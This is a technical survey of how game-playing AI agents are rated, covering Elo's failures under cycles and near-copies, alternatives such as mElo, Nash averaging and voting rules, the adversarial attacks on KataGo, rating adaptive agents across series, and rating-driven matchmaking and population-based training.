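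Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on published results for seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, and an older program called Zen. Three of the eight form a cycle, including a version of AlphaGo with only a value network, which judges positions, and one with only a policy network, which proposes moves.

| | Observed | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value AlphaGo beats policy AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
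| Policy AlphaGo beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and mElo predicts all three correctly. Some of this improvement is automatic, because mElo fits two extra numbers per player to only 28 win rates among the eight players, and the comparison seems to check it against those same win rates. A better test would fit the ratings to some of the games and check them against the rest.

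Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, also found cycles among human players. They drew on more than a billion online games and found cycles at every level, most of them at middling ratings. If training runs follow the same pattern, versions of an agent from the middle of a run would be the hardest to describe with one number.

### When Elo gets a clear order wrong

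Elo can also fail without any cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player games in which player 1 beats both of the others and player 2 beats player 3, so the ranking is clear. For example, player 1 might win 55 per cent of games against each opponent, while player 2 wins 90 per cent against player 3.

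If each pair plays the same number of games, player 1 wins 110 of every 200 games and player 2 wins 135. The fit therefore rates player 2 about 63 points above player 1, even though player 1 beats player 2 more often than not. This happens whenever player 2's win rate against player 3 exceeds 3p − 1, where p is player 1's win rate. Here p is 0.55, so the threshold is 65 per cent.

The game is transitive but not additive. Elo assumes that rating gaps add up, so if player 1 narrowly beats player 2 and player 2 crushes player 3, player 1 should crush player 3 too. This can easily fail when player 1 is a cautious agent that edges out everyone and player 2 is an aggressive one that crushes weak opponents. Whether Elo's order is wrong depends on the purpose. Player 2 would win more games in a round-robin tournament, but player 1 is the better choice for a match between the two.

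Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers, u and v, instead of one rating, and predict results from u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>u<sub>j</sub>, which is the term mElo adds to Elo, used on its own. They show that one pair per player describes either an order or a full cycle, and that any table is a sum of these patterns, at most one of which is an order. The method ranked their three-player example correctly and predicted results better than Elo on tables from several real games.

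The method can fail even when the game is transitive. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) found a transitive game that it breaks into two cycles and no order. They fix this by compressing the win margins before fitting Elo, until a narrow win counts almost as much as a large one. They prove that with enough compression the ratings always respect a transitive order. But compression also makes the ratings sensitive to luck. If a measured win rate of 51 per cent counts nearly as much as 99 per cent, a few lucky games between close rivals can change the ranking.

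### Why near-copies distort ratings

Adding copies of a player does no harm when the additive model is right, since the copies only supply more evidence for the same ratings. If the model is wrong, the ratings can't fit every result, and the errors fall where there are the fewest games, so adding copies changes which results are fitted badly.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example with three agents. A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent, and A beats C 90 per cent. This is what a fit with equal numbers of games per pair predicts for A against C:

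| Copies of B in the pool | A's lead over C | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 221 | 78% |
| 10 | 88 | 62% |
| Very many | 49 | 57% |

Lanctot and colleagues report 63.1 per cent for ten copies. A and C have not changed, but each now faces ten copies of B and only one other opponent, so the fit mostly reflects their narrow results against B and gives little weight to A's 90 per cent against C.

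Copies can also change the ranking. If the circling learner had stopped after four versions, the pool would hold two rocks, one paper and one scissors. Paper would be rated 46 points above rock and scissors 46 points below it, so paper would be the favourite against scissors, even though scissors beats paper. As more rocks were added, the gap between paper and scissors would approach 400 points.

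Neighbouring saved versions from one training run share almost all of their training, so they tend to have the same style and weaknesses. If a pool contains 50 versions from one run and one from each of three others, every rating mostly measures how well a player does against the first run. A method that counters that run's style will look strong, and saving versions twice as often would make it look even stronger. mElo ratings can be distorted in the same way.

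The simplest correction is to give each family of near-copies the weight of one player. If each game against one of the ten copies of B counts as a tenth of a game, the prediction for A against C returns to 78 per cent. Someone still has to decide what counts as a family. Grouping versions by training run is a reasonable default, but two versions with nearly the same win rate against every opponent belong together even if they came from different runs.

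Nash averaging, the other method in Balduzzi and colleagues' paper, automates this decision. It finds a mix of agents that no other mix beats on average, measured in log-odds. Such a mix is a Nash equilibrium, and if there are several, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread weights. Each agent's score is its average log-odds against that mix. Adding a second copy of an agent never changes any agent's score. In the four-version pool, for example, paper and scissors each get a third of the weight and the two rocks share the remaining third, so all four scores are equal.

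But the scores can jump when the results barely change. Suppose A beats B 82 per cent of the time, B beats C 82 per cent, and A and C are almost level. If C wins 50.1 per cent of its games against A, the three form a cycle and get equal scores. If A wins 50.1 per cent, A beats everyone and takes all the weight, and B drops 261 points behind. You couldn't distinguish these two cases with any realistic number of games. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump, and also warn that the method takes an adversarial view and doesn't let the user decide which opponents matter.

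A version of Nash averaging for agents that perform separate tasks weights the tasks as well as the agents. Lanctot and colleagues found that it used only four of 54 Atari games to compare eight agents. After they added human scores and a random player, it again used four games, but only one was the same.

### Ranking by votes

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating evaluation as an election. Each game or task is a voter whose ballot ranks the agents that took part, and a voting rule combines the ballots. Because a ballot contains only an order, the method can combine results in different units, such as points and finishing times.

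The choice of rule depends on which properties the organiser wants. An agent that beats every other agent in head-to-head votes is called a Condorcet winner, and it seems odd not to rank it first. In one example with five events, Elo gives two agents the same rating although one of them is a Condorcet winner. An organiser may also want clones of an agent to have no effect on the ranking, and may want an agent that wins in each of two separate sets of games to also win when the sets are combined.

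| Rule | Picks a Condorcet winner | Ignores clones | Consistent when sets are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (points for each place) | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland (counts head-to-head wins) | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No deterministic rule can have both the first and the last property. Maximal lotteries avoids this limit by returning probabilities. It works like Nash averaging but uses the margin of votes between each pair of agents instead of log-odds. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the calculation on the remaining agents.

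All these rules rank agents but, unlike Elo, don't forecast the next game. They also ignore how much one agent outscored another on a task. Near-ties are still a problem. In the example with A, B and C above, maximal lotteries also switches between a three-way cycle and a single winner. The margins also need adjusting when pairs in a league play unequal numbers of games, because a win rate of 55 per cent over 1,000 games gives a bigger majority than 90 per cent over 100. Lanctot and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work.

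The paper compared several voting rules with Elo on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. Each method ranked the players from about nine-tenths of the games and then predicted the finishing order in the rest. Copeland made the fewest errors. Both Copeland and approval voting, which counts how often a player finishes in the top two or three, made significantly fewer errors than Elo, while Borda made more. This is decent evidence that voting rules can predict well in games with many players. The comparison left out maximal lotteries, the rule the paper recommends, because its table would have needed 2.8 billion entries for the 52,958 players, so the results don't support that rule.

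### Elo often predicts well anyway

Elo may still be worth using, because a wrong model can give good forecasts. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) first checked whether the Bradley–Terry model holds in eight large sets of results. They fitted ratings to half of the games, then tested whether those ratings improved a fresh Bradley–Terry fit to the other half, which they shouldn't if the model is right. For the two sets with few players and many games, they used a test designed to detect cycles. The model failed the tests in all eight sets.

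They then had several systems predict each game from the earlier ones. The last four columns below give the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a system gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and guessing 50 per cent every time scores 0.693.

| Data | Players | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | mElo | Pair by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju (similar to Gomoku) | 5,000 | 50 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
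| Chess | 185,000 | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 15,000 | 201 | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Go | 426,000 | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone decks | 27 | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

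"Pair by pair" uses each pair's past win rate. In Chatbot Arena, the players are language models, and people vote for the better of two answers.

In the first six sets, a system with one skill number per player gave the best forecasts. Tang and colleagues reasonably count this as a success for Elo and its relatives, but plain Elo did slightly worse than mElo in chess and clearly worse in Go, where TrueSkill beat both.

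This is because a system's total loss has two parts. The first is the error that would remain even with the best possible ratings, which is larger for a simple model. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from having to learn those ratings from results, which is larger for a complicated model. Tang and colleagues show that Elo's average regret is at most proportional to √(N/T), with N players and T games, even if the model is wrong and skills change. They have no such guarantee for mElo.

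Simulations support this account. With 1,000 players and 100,000 games, most of the 499,500 possible pairs never meet, and Elo predicted better than the more flexible systems. With 100 players and the same number of games, each pair meets about 20 times, and the flexible systems could predict better than Elo. In the real data, the flexible systems overtook Elo at very roughly 1,000 games per player in the pool. When Tang and colleagues kept only the most active Go and chess players, mElo overtook Elo there too.

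This defence of Elo therefore applies much better to an open ladder, where an entry may play 30 or 50 games, than to a pool of frozen versions. The badminton pool in *ShuttleArena* has 2,900 rallies per version, counted the same way. With that much data, simplicity is a weak reason to accept a poor fit, and the full table of win rates is itself a good forecast.

A good average forecast also doesn't guarantee a correct order. Tang and colleagues construct a league of five players with a clear order from 1 to 5, in which only four pairs ever meet:

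| Match | Stronger player wins |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% |
| 2 against 4 | 70% |
| 3 against 5 | 99% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% |

Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60 per cent of games, but Elo rates player 3 about 640 points higher. Player 3 has played only the weakest player, whom player 2 would also beat 99 per cent of the time. With 10,000 simulated games, the bootstrap intervals for the two ratings were far apart. The pair-by-pair check doesn't detect the problem either, because four rating gaps can match four win rates exactly. Errors in the model can be detected only if the pool contains loops of matches.

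### KataGo and the opponents nobody had tried

Even a complete table of results covers only the players in it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. A new agent was trained only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass.

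Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, a weakness that a simple rule fixed. The second, trained with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, lured it into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Until shortly before the capture, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99 per cent. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

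The attacker beats KataGo but otherwise plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. KataGo would easily beat those amateurs, so the three form a cycle that no set of ratings can describe. The attacker's results against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, while its results against amateurs would put it thousands of points below.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The ratings didn't reveal it because the rating pools consisted mostly of programs trained in much the same way. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the technique from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online in more than 90 per cent of games. Other people have used it against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

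A rating measures an agent's average strength against a pool. The agent's worst-case strength is how well it does against its hardest possible opponent, including any that nobody has built yet. This is usually measured by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would score against the agent than against perfect play. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play gives each side half the points, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Adding the attacker to the pool would barely lower KataGo's average score. If KataGo won 90 per cent of its games against 30 other opponents, one more opponent that nearly always beat it would lower its overall score to 87 per cent.

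Defences so far have stopped known attacks but not new ones. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games. After more training, the attacker's win rate rose back up to 47 per cent, this time against KataGo with search.

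Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks and two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the vulnerability.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
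|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (a different trick) | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The different trick gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The other attacks all still involve rings. KataGo's developer confirms this for the last two rows in commenting on *Beyond the Board*.

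After the nine rounds, the final program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so testing it against a pool of only those opponents would have made it look safe. But the separately trained attacker beat it using less than 5 per cent of the program's training computation. The defence did make attacks harder, since that attacker won only 4 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions.

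Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that meets only opponents that play as it does may never explore such positions. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or with methods that maintain a varied population of agents, but they haven't shown that either would work. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how vulnerable KataGo is now.

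Exploitability is hard to report because a search for weaknesses can only give a lower limit. A published figure should be accompanied by the attacker's training budget, its access to the agent and the amount of search the agent used. It also helps to try more than one kind of attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which needs no training and searches for game situations in which an agent plays badly. This takes much less computation than training a new opponent. Any search for weaknesses has to be repeated from scratch for each new version of the agent. Someone who had tested the May 2023 KataGo only with the original attacker would have wrongly concluded that the weakness was almost gone.

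## Rating agents that adapt to the opponent they are playing

KataGo's network stayed the same while the attacker trained against it, but some agents change during a match. A learning agent can update its network after each round, an AI that writes programs can revise its code, and a language model can read notes on earlier rounds even though its weights never change. The agent that plays the tenth round against an opponent then differs from the one that played the first, so a rating describes the agent over a particular number of rounds rather than any one version of it.

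### How the length of a series changes the rating

A series is a run of rounds against the same opponent. Suppose an agent wins 30 per cent of its first ten rounds against a fixed opponent rated 1500, then works out how to beat it and wins 70 per cent of all later rounds. If the agent forgets everything between series, its rating depends on how long each series lasts:

| Rounds per series | Share of rounds won | Elo rating |
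|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 1353 |
| 20 | 50% | 1500 |
| 40 | 60% | 1570 |
| 100 | 66% | 1615 |

A steady agent that wins 55 per cent of rounds throughout a series would be rated 1535 whatever the series length. It would rank above the adapting agent in series of 20 rounds and below it in series of 40. Each ranking is correct for someone who plans to use the agents for that many rounds. Updating Elo after every round wouldn't solve this problem, because the adapting agent's rating would lag behind its improvement during one series and then be too high at the start of the next.

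If the opponent learns too, a player can have a good record even as its chance of winning falls. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) describes a simple game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, each trying to take the last one. The player's strategy works only if the opponent makes a mistake in one position, and the opponent becomes less likely to make it each time that position comes up. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 80 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its current value after every game. The player would win about 51 per cent of the first 20 games, but would have only a 29 per cent chance of winning the next one.

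### Why 400 rounds can be worth 16 games

A confidence interval can be too narrow because adaptation usually works better in some series than in others. The jump from 30 to 70 per cent doesn't cause this by itself. Suppose the agent finds a winning approach in three-quarters of its series and then wins 85 per cent of the rounds after the tenth. In the other series it finds none and wins 25 per cent. The average for late rounds is still 70 per cent, but rounds in the same series tend to have the same result.

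| How 400 rounds are divided | Standard error if rounds were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 series of 20 | 2.5 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points |
| 4 series of 100 | 2.4 percentage points | 11.8 percentage points |

In the second case, 400 rounds carry about as much information as 16 independent games. Playing more series would help, but making each one longer would hardly help.

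The linked rounds of *CodeClash* probably behave similarly. In most of its games, one-sided tournaments were common and close ones were rare, although mismatched pairs of models would cause some of that even if the rounds were independent. Yang and colleagues compute their bootstrap intervals by resampling whole tournaments, and *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) resamples whole board-game matches. With only four series, though, even the bootstrap estimates the error poorly.

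### Wrestling robots that adapt between rounds

*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment on adaptation within a series. Two simulated robots wrestle in a ring, and one wins by pushing the other out or making its body touch the ground. The three kinds of robot, Ant, Bug and Spider, have four, six and eight legs respectively. At equal mass, Bug beat Spider 90 per cent of the time. The researchers made Ant and Spider heavier until all three pairings were close to even, so that body type gave little advantage before adaptation began.

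Each series had 100 rounds, usually of three bouts each. The researchers compared agents that didn't adapt with agents that used one of three methods:

- In RL², a network with memory also receives its past rewards and keeps its memory for the whole series, so its behaviour can change while its weights stay the same.
- In tracking, the ordinary training algorithm keeps running during the series.
- In meta-learning, earlier training has prepared the agent to learn quickly. It has found a starting network from which three small updates, based on recent bouts, should give a good policy for the next round.

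They tested the methods in two ways:

| | Scripted opponents | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A later saved version each round, whatever the agent did | Another agent, free to adapt by its own method |
| Tested agent | Free to adapt between rounds | Free to adapt between rounds |
| Start of each series | Same starting versions | Both agents reset |
| Amount of play | 100 series per pairing | 1,000 series between random pairs |
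| Result | Win rate in each round | One win, loss or draw per series, used for TrueSkill |

The comparison is fair because every method faces the same scripted sequence of improving opponents. In the last 25 rounds, averaged over the nine pairings of bodies, agents with meta-learning won 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent for tracking and 32 per cent for RL². Meta-learning had the highest win rate in eight pairings, although many of the confidence intervals overlap. It won less than half of the rounds in eight of the nine pairings. The agents had only three bouts per round to learn from, while each new opponent version had trained on another 90.

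The ranking of the methods also depended on how many bouts the agents had per round. With more bouts, meta-learning's results barely changed, but tracking improved and could compete with these opponents once it had more than about 50 bouts. A ranking from three-bout rounds is therefore a poor guide to how the methods will compare when agents have much longer to learn.

The population had 105 agents, combining the three bodies, seven pairings of network type and adaptation method, and five stages of training. An agent won a series by winning the most rounds, with a margin of at least 5 per cent. These are the TrueSkill values, μ − 3σ, of the five best agents whose networks had memory and the best one without:

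| Robot | Network | Adaptation | μ − 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | With memory | Meta-learning | 31.7 |
| Ant | With memory | Meta-learning | 30.8 |
| Bug | With memory | Tracking | 29.1 |
| Ant | With memory | RL² | 28.6 |
| Ant | With memory | None | 28.4 |
| Bug | Without memory | Meta-learning | 23.4 |

Al-Shedivat and colleagues conclude that meta-learning was the best method, since it rated highest for each type of network and body. But the type of network mattered more. An Ant with memory that didn't adapt ranked well above every memoryless agent that adapted, because the rating combines an agent's strength at the start of a series with what it gains during it.

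The fairest comparison in the table is between the two Ants with memory that differ only in whether they used meta-learning, and their ratings are 2.4 points apart. Each agent played about 19 series on average, which leaves σ at roughly 1.7 even if we knew the opponents' skills exactly. The gap is therefore only about one standard error of the difference. Meta-learning's consistent lead across bodies and networks is better evidence than any single gap.

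The researchers also made ten copies of each agent, then repeatedly removed the losers of random series and duplicated the winners. After ten generations, meta-learners dominated the population. But their advantage may depend on opponents changing gradually. In a separate training test, a memoryless Ant learned to do reasonably well only if its opponent made no more than four updates at a time.

### Comparing learning algorithms with several measures

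Wins and losses poorly summarize a game in which both players can do well or badly. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) compared 11 algorithms on 600 such games, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Every algorithm played every other and a copy of itself in each game, which made 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and the researchers recorded only the last 10,000.

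They treated average payoff as the main measure. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and treats the opponent as part of the environment, averaged 0.714. RVσ(t), which gradually shifts towards actions that pay better, averaged 0.710. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but both did significantly better than the other nine. Other measures helped to explain these results:

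- Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best single action, if the opponent had made the same moves. Q-learning's average was the lowest, at 0.008 per round.
- A player's maxmin value is the average payoff it can guarantee against any opponent. Q-learning fell below it in 1.8 per cent of matches, compared with 28.9 per cent for minimax-Q, an algorithm designed for hostile opponents.
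- At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. An algorithm called AWESOME reached one in 54.3 per cent of its matches, more often than the others.

Reaching an equilibrium didn't guarantee a good payoff. AWESOME nearly always reached one when playing a copy of itself, but earned less in those games than against other opponents. Low regret can also be misleading when the opponent adapts, because a different action would have led to different replies. In the Traveller's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is among the worst outcomes, higher regret correlated with higher payoffs for almost every algorithm.

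The best choice of algorithm also depended on the opponent. One of the 11, called "determined", picks the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff and never changes its strategy. It was the best choice against RVσ(t) and among the best against Q-learning, since a learning opponent may come to accept that equilibrium. A single average would not show this and would change with the mix of opponents, so Zawadzki and colleagues also publish the payoffs for every pair of algorithms. These results rule out minimax-Q, a variant of it and random play, since for each, one other algorithm got a higher payoff against every opponent.

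The averages leave out the first 90,000 rounds, so they don't show how quickly an algorithm learns. On this measure, the agent from the first example would score 70 per cent. New settings for RVσ(t) were also chosen by hand after the published ones performed very poorly, but most other algorithms were left at their published settings, so careful tuning might change the ranking.

### Testing a revision against archived opponents

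When several agents revise their strategies at once, a better strategy can earn less because the opponents have improved too. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, deal with this by comparing each proposed revision with the incumbent, the strategy it would replace. Their method, OASE, uses four language-model agents that follow short written rules. In each generation, a language model proposes four revisions of each agent's rules, and the test works like this:

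1. Pick an archived set of opponents from the last eight generations.
2. Play the incumbent and the revision separately against these opponents. Both have the same random seed, which fixes the private information and tie-breaks, and the same memory of earlier generations. The archived opponents have a standard neutral memory.
3. Subtract the incumbent's payoff from the revision's.
4. Repeat this 64 times, and consider the revision only if its average gain is at least 0.005.

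If several revisions pass, OASE chooses among them by their gain and by how much they differ from the other agents' rules. It then updates all four agents at the same time.

Let X and Y be the payoffs of the revision and the incumbent. With m pairs, the variance of the average gain is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}{m}.$$

Under the same conditions, the two payoffs tend to be high or low together, which makes their covariance positive and reduces the variance of their difference. In auctions, pairing reduced this variance to 50.3 per cent of its unpaired value, so an unpaired test would need about twice as many games for the same precision.

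The threshold of 0.005 for accepting a revision may still be too low. Zhang and colleagues report a variance of 0.00056 for the estimated gain, which is a standard error of about 0.024. At that noise level, a revision with a true average gain of zero would pass about 42 per cent of the time, and each agent has four chances per generation. The four agents together accepted an average of only 0.78 revisions per generation, so either most revisions were worse than the incumbent or the noise was usually smaller. They also describe a stricter rule that raises the threshold when the estimate is noisy, which seems safer.

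Zhang and colleagues compared OASE with a method that revises strategies after reflecting on recent results, but they didn't use a paired test. In sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays their own bid, OASE's agents ended 0.057 from the equilibrium strategy, while the other method's agents ended 0.133 from it. But OASE mostly kept its agents from drifting from a good starting point, and agents that never changed might have done as well. In a market game where firms choose how much to produce, OASE reduced the distance from equilibrium from 0.109 to 0.065, compared with 0.077 for the other method. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test which part of OASE was responsible.

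The archived opponents can't respond to the revision during the paired test, so a revision may pass by exploiting a weakness that live opponents would soon fix. The test is therefore worth following with complete series against opponents that can adapt.

### Setting up and reporting a series

Each series should count as one result, scored either as a win for the agent that took more rounds or as the share of rounds won. Counting only the winner makes rating gaps larger. An agent that wins each round with a probability of 55 per cent has a lead of 35 Elo points when rounds are rated individually. Over 100 independent rounds, it would win about 84 per cent of series (counting ties as half), a lead of 290 points. Ratings based on series wins are therefore comparable only if all the series have the same length. Using the share of rounds won keeps ratings on the per-round scale, and resampling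 whole series gives confidence intervals for them.

The organiser should fix the length of a series in advance to match how long the agent will face an opponent in use, then check whether another length changes the result. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained agents to influence a learning opponent in simple repeated games, then tested them in series of 50 and 100 rounds and found similar results. Fu and colleagues justified 100 rounds of poker by showing that each player's cumulative win rate changed by less than 0.02 percentage points per round after round 50. This is a reasonable check on card luck but a weak test for adaptation, because a cumulative average changes slowly. An agent whose win rate rose by almost 10 percentage points between rounds 50 and 300 would pass.

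A report also needs to state what each player can remember and change. In *CodeClash*, a model retains only what it has written into its program's files. In *SOM* (2026), the first test episode starts with the history of five practice episodes, so its opening rounds aren't the players' first meeting. *RevengeBench* (2026) keeps one player's program fixed while an AI, after each of five rounds, revises another program to beat it. This makes the results easier to interpret, because any trend beyond luck must come from the player that changes. When both players adapt, it helps to run some series in which one of them loses its memory after every round.

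Results for early and late rounds should be reported separately, with the split early enough to show fast adaptation. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested an agent built to adapt over 2,000 hands of simple card games. In 18 of 20 combinations of game and opponent, its average reward in the first thousand hands was within 0.04 of its average in the second thousand. One reason was that it had adapted to the weakest opponent too early for this comparison to detect, and the paper recommends measuring changes within the first hundred hands. Running an agent known to adapt is a useful check on any such measure.

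The order of opponents can affect both the rating and the agent. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) averaged Elo ratings over three tournaments with different random match orders, which reduces the effect of order on the rating updates. If an agent remembers earlier opponents, its result against one opponent may depend on which others it has already played. Resetting its memory before each series prevents this. If the organiser also wants to measure how well the agent carries lessons from one opponent to the next, separate copies of the agent can start fresh and meet the opponents in different orders. With three opponents there are only six possible orders, so the organiser can use them all equally often.

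## When ratings choose opponents and decide which agents survive

What an agent learns depends on its opponents, and many training systems pick those opponents by rating. The agent learns from each game, the result changes its rating, and the new rating determines its next opponent. An error in the rating can therefore affect what the agent learns as well as its ranking. Zanetti's guarantee assumes that the result of a game doesn't affect a player's later skill, which isn't true in this loop.

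In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III. They calculated Elo ratings from the training games and used these to favour teammates and opponents of similar skill. The result of an even game is uncertain, so the agent can learn from winning or losing it.

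This loop often corrects its own errors. An agent underrated by 300 points will win about 85 per cent of its games against opponents who match its rating, gaining about 11 points per game at K = 32. The correction fails if the agent never meets the players whose results against it would show that its rating is wrong.

### Two groups that never meet

Jabin and Junca (2014), in *A continuous model for ratings*, studied Elo in a large pool where the chance of two players meeting depends on the gap between their ratings. In their model, every player has a fixed strength, and each game changes the ratings only slightly. If any two players might meet, however far apart their ratings, the rating differences converge to the true differences in strength, and the error shrinks exponentially.

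If only players with similar ratings meet, the ratings still settle, but sometimes at the wrong values. The pool can split into groups that never play each other. The rating differences within each group are then correct, but each group's ratings are shifted by a constant that depends on their starting values.

For example, an organiser might give agents from one training run a starting rating of 1200 and those from a later run 1800, and allow games only between agents rated within 200 points of each other.

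| Agent | True strength | Starting rating | Settled rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1600 | 1200 | 1250 |
| B | 1500 | 1200 | 1150 |
| C | 1500 | 1800 | 1850 |
| D | 1400 | 1800 | 1750 |

A would beat D in 76 per cent of games, but the ratings predict 5 per cent. No game will correct this error, because A and D are 500 rating points apart, too far to be matched with each other.

Jabin and Junca point out that this failure is easy to detect because it always leaves a gap in the distribution of ratings. Here, no player is rated between 1250 and 1750. If the agents are learning, the failure harms their training as well as their ratings. Suppose A and B both become 300 points stronger. Their ratings stay the same, so they keep playing only each other when they could be learning from C and D.

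The model averages out luck. In a real league, luck could reconnect two groups that are just outside each other's range, but at K = 32 it typically moves each rating in the example by only about 37 points, far too little to close this gap.

Even without a gap, the ratings can take a long time to settle, and they could look stable long before they are accurate. In a chain of ten agents of similar strength, each agent plays only its neighbours. If the ratings are too high at one end and too low at the other, halving the error at K = 32 takes about 280 games per agent, compared with about 14 if everyone plays everyone.

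Adding some random pairings solves the problem. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that with random games, the ratings approach a single long-run distribution. In the four-agent example, about 50 games between the groups would reduce the 700-point error in the offset between them to about 100. A small share of random games is enough, but a smaller share makes the correction slower. In Jabin and Junca's proof, the guaranteed speed of convergence is proportional to the smallest chance that any two players meet.

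These proofs don't cover agents that learn from the games. Düring and colleagues describe an extension by Krupp in which players grow stronger as they play. After subtracting the shared growth, she too proved convergence for the case where everyone plays everyone.

### Players who guard their ratings

People can also interfere with matchmaking. Herbrich and colleagues observed that Xbox Live players often treated their displayed skill as a reward or punishment. Some tried to protect or raise it by choosing their opponents carefully, cheating or no longer playing.

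Stopping works because the player keeps any points gained by luck. At K = 32, luck alone often leaves an Elo rating 50 points too high. Choosing weak opponents helps on average only if they are overrated or have a weakness that this player can exploit. If all the ratings are correct, the expected change is zero.

A developer with an agent on an open ladder can also choose its opponents or stop playing when its rating peaks. Automatic matchmaking removes the choice of opponent, and requiring a minimum number of recent games, as in *MINDGAMES*, makes it harder to stop at a peak.

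Matchmaking by skill does benefit players, however. In another test on the Halo 2 data, Herbrich and colleagues kept only the head-to-head games that each system rated as well matched. With TrueSkill, even players with very few games mostly won between 35 and 65 per cent of the time. On Xbox Live, new players who kept losing their first few games had pulled the whole skill distribution below its starting point. This effect disappeared after a reset with tighter matchmaking.

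### Replacing weak agents with copies of strong ones

Population-based training also uses ratings to decide which agents survive. Many agents learn at the same time, and the program regularly replaces low-rated ones with altered copies of higher-rated ones. This selects for good networks and hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that ordinary training leaves fixed.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used this method to train 32 agents to play simulated two-a-side football. It worked like this:

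1. Draw four agents at random for each match. They learn from it, and the result updates their Elo ratings with K = 0.1, using each team's average rating to predict the score.
2. After an agent has learned from 2 billion frames of play, compare it with another agent drawn at random. Wait at least 400 million frames before checking it again. An agent that was itself replaced in the last 400 million frames can't serve as a parent.
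3. If the ratings give the first agent less than a 47 per cent chance of beating the other, overwrite its network with a copy of the other's.
4. Copy each hyperparameter with a probability of one half, then give each a 10 per cent chance of a random change.
5. Pause the new copy's learning until it has collected fresh experience.

In the football experiment, the agents improved quickly once copying began. Jaderberg and colleagues had used a similar method for Capture the Flag, where ratings influenced both which agents played each other and which were copied. The football matches were random, so ratings affected an agent's opponents only by changing which agents were in the pool.

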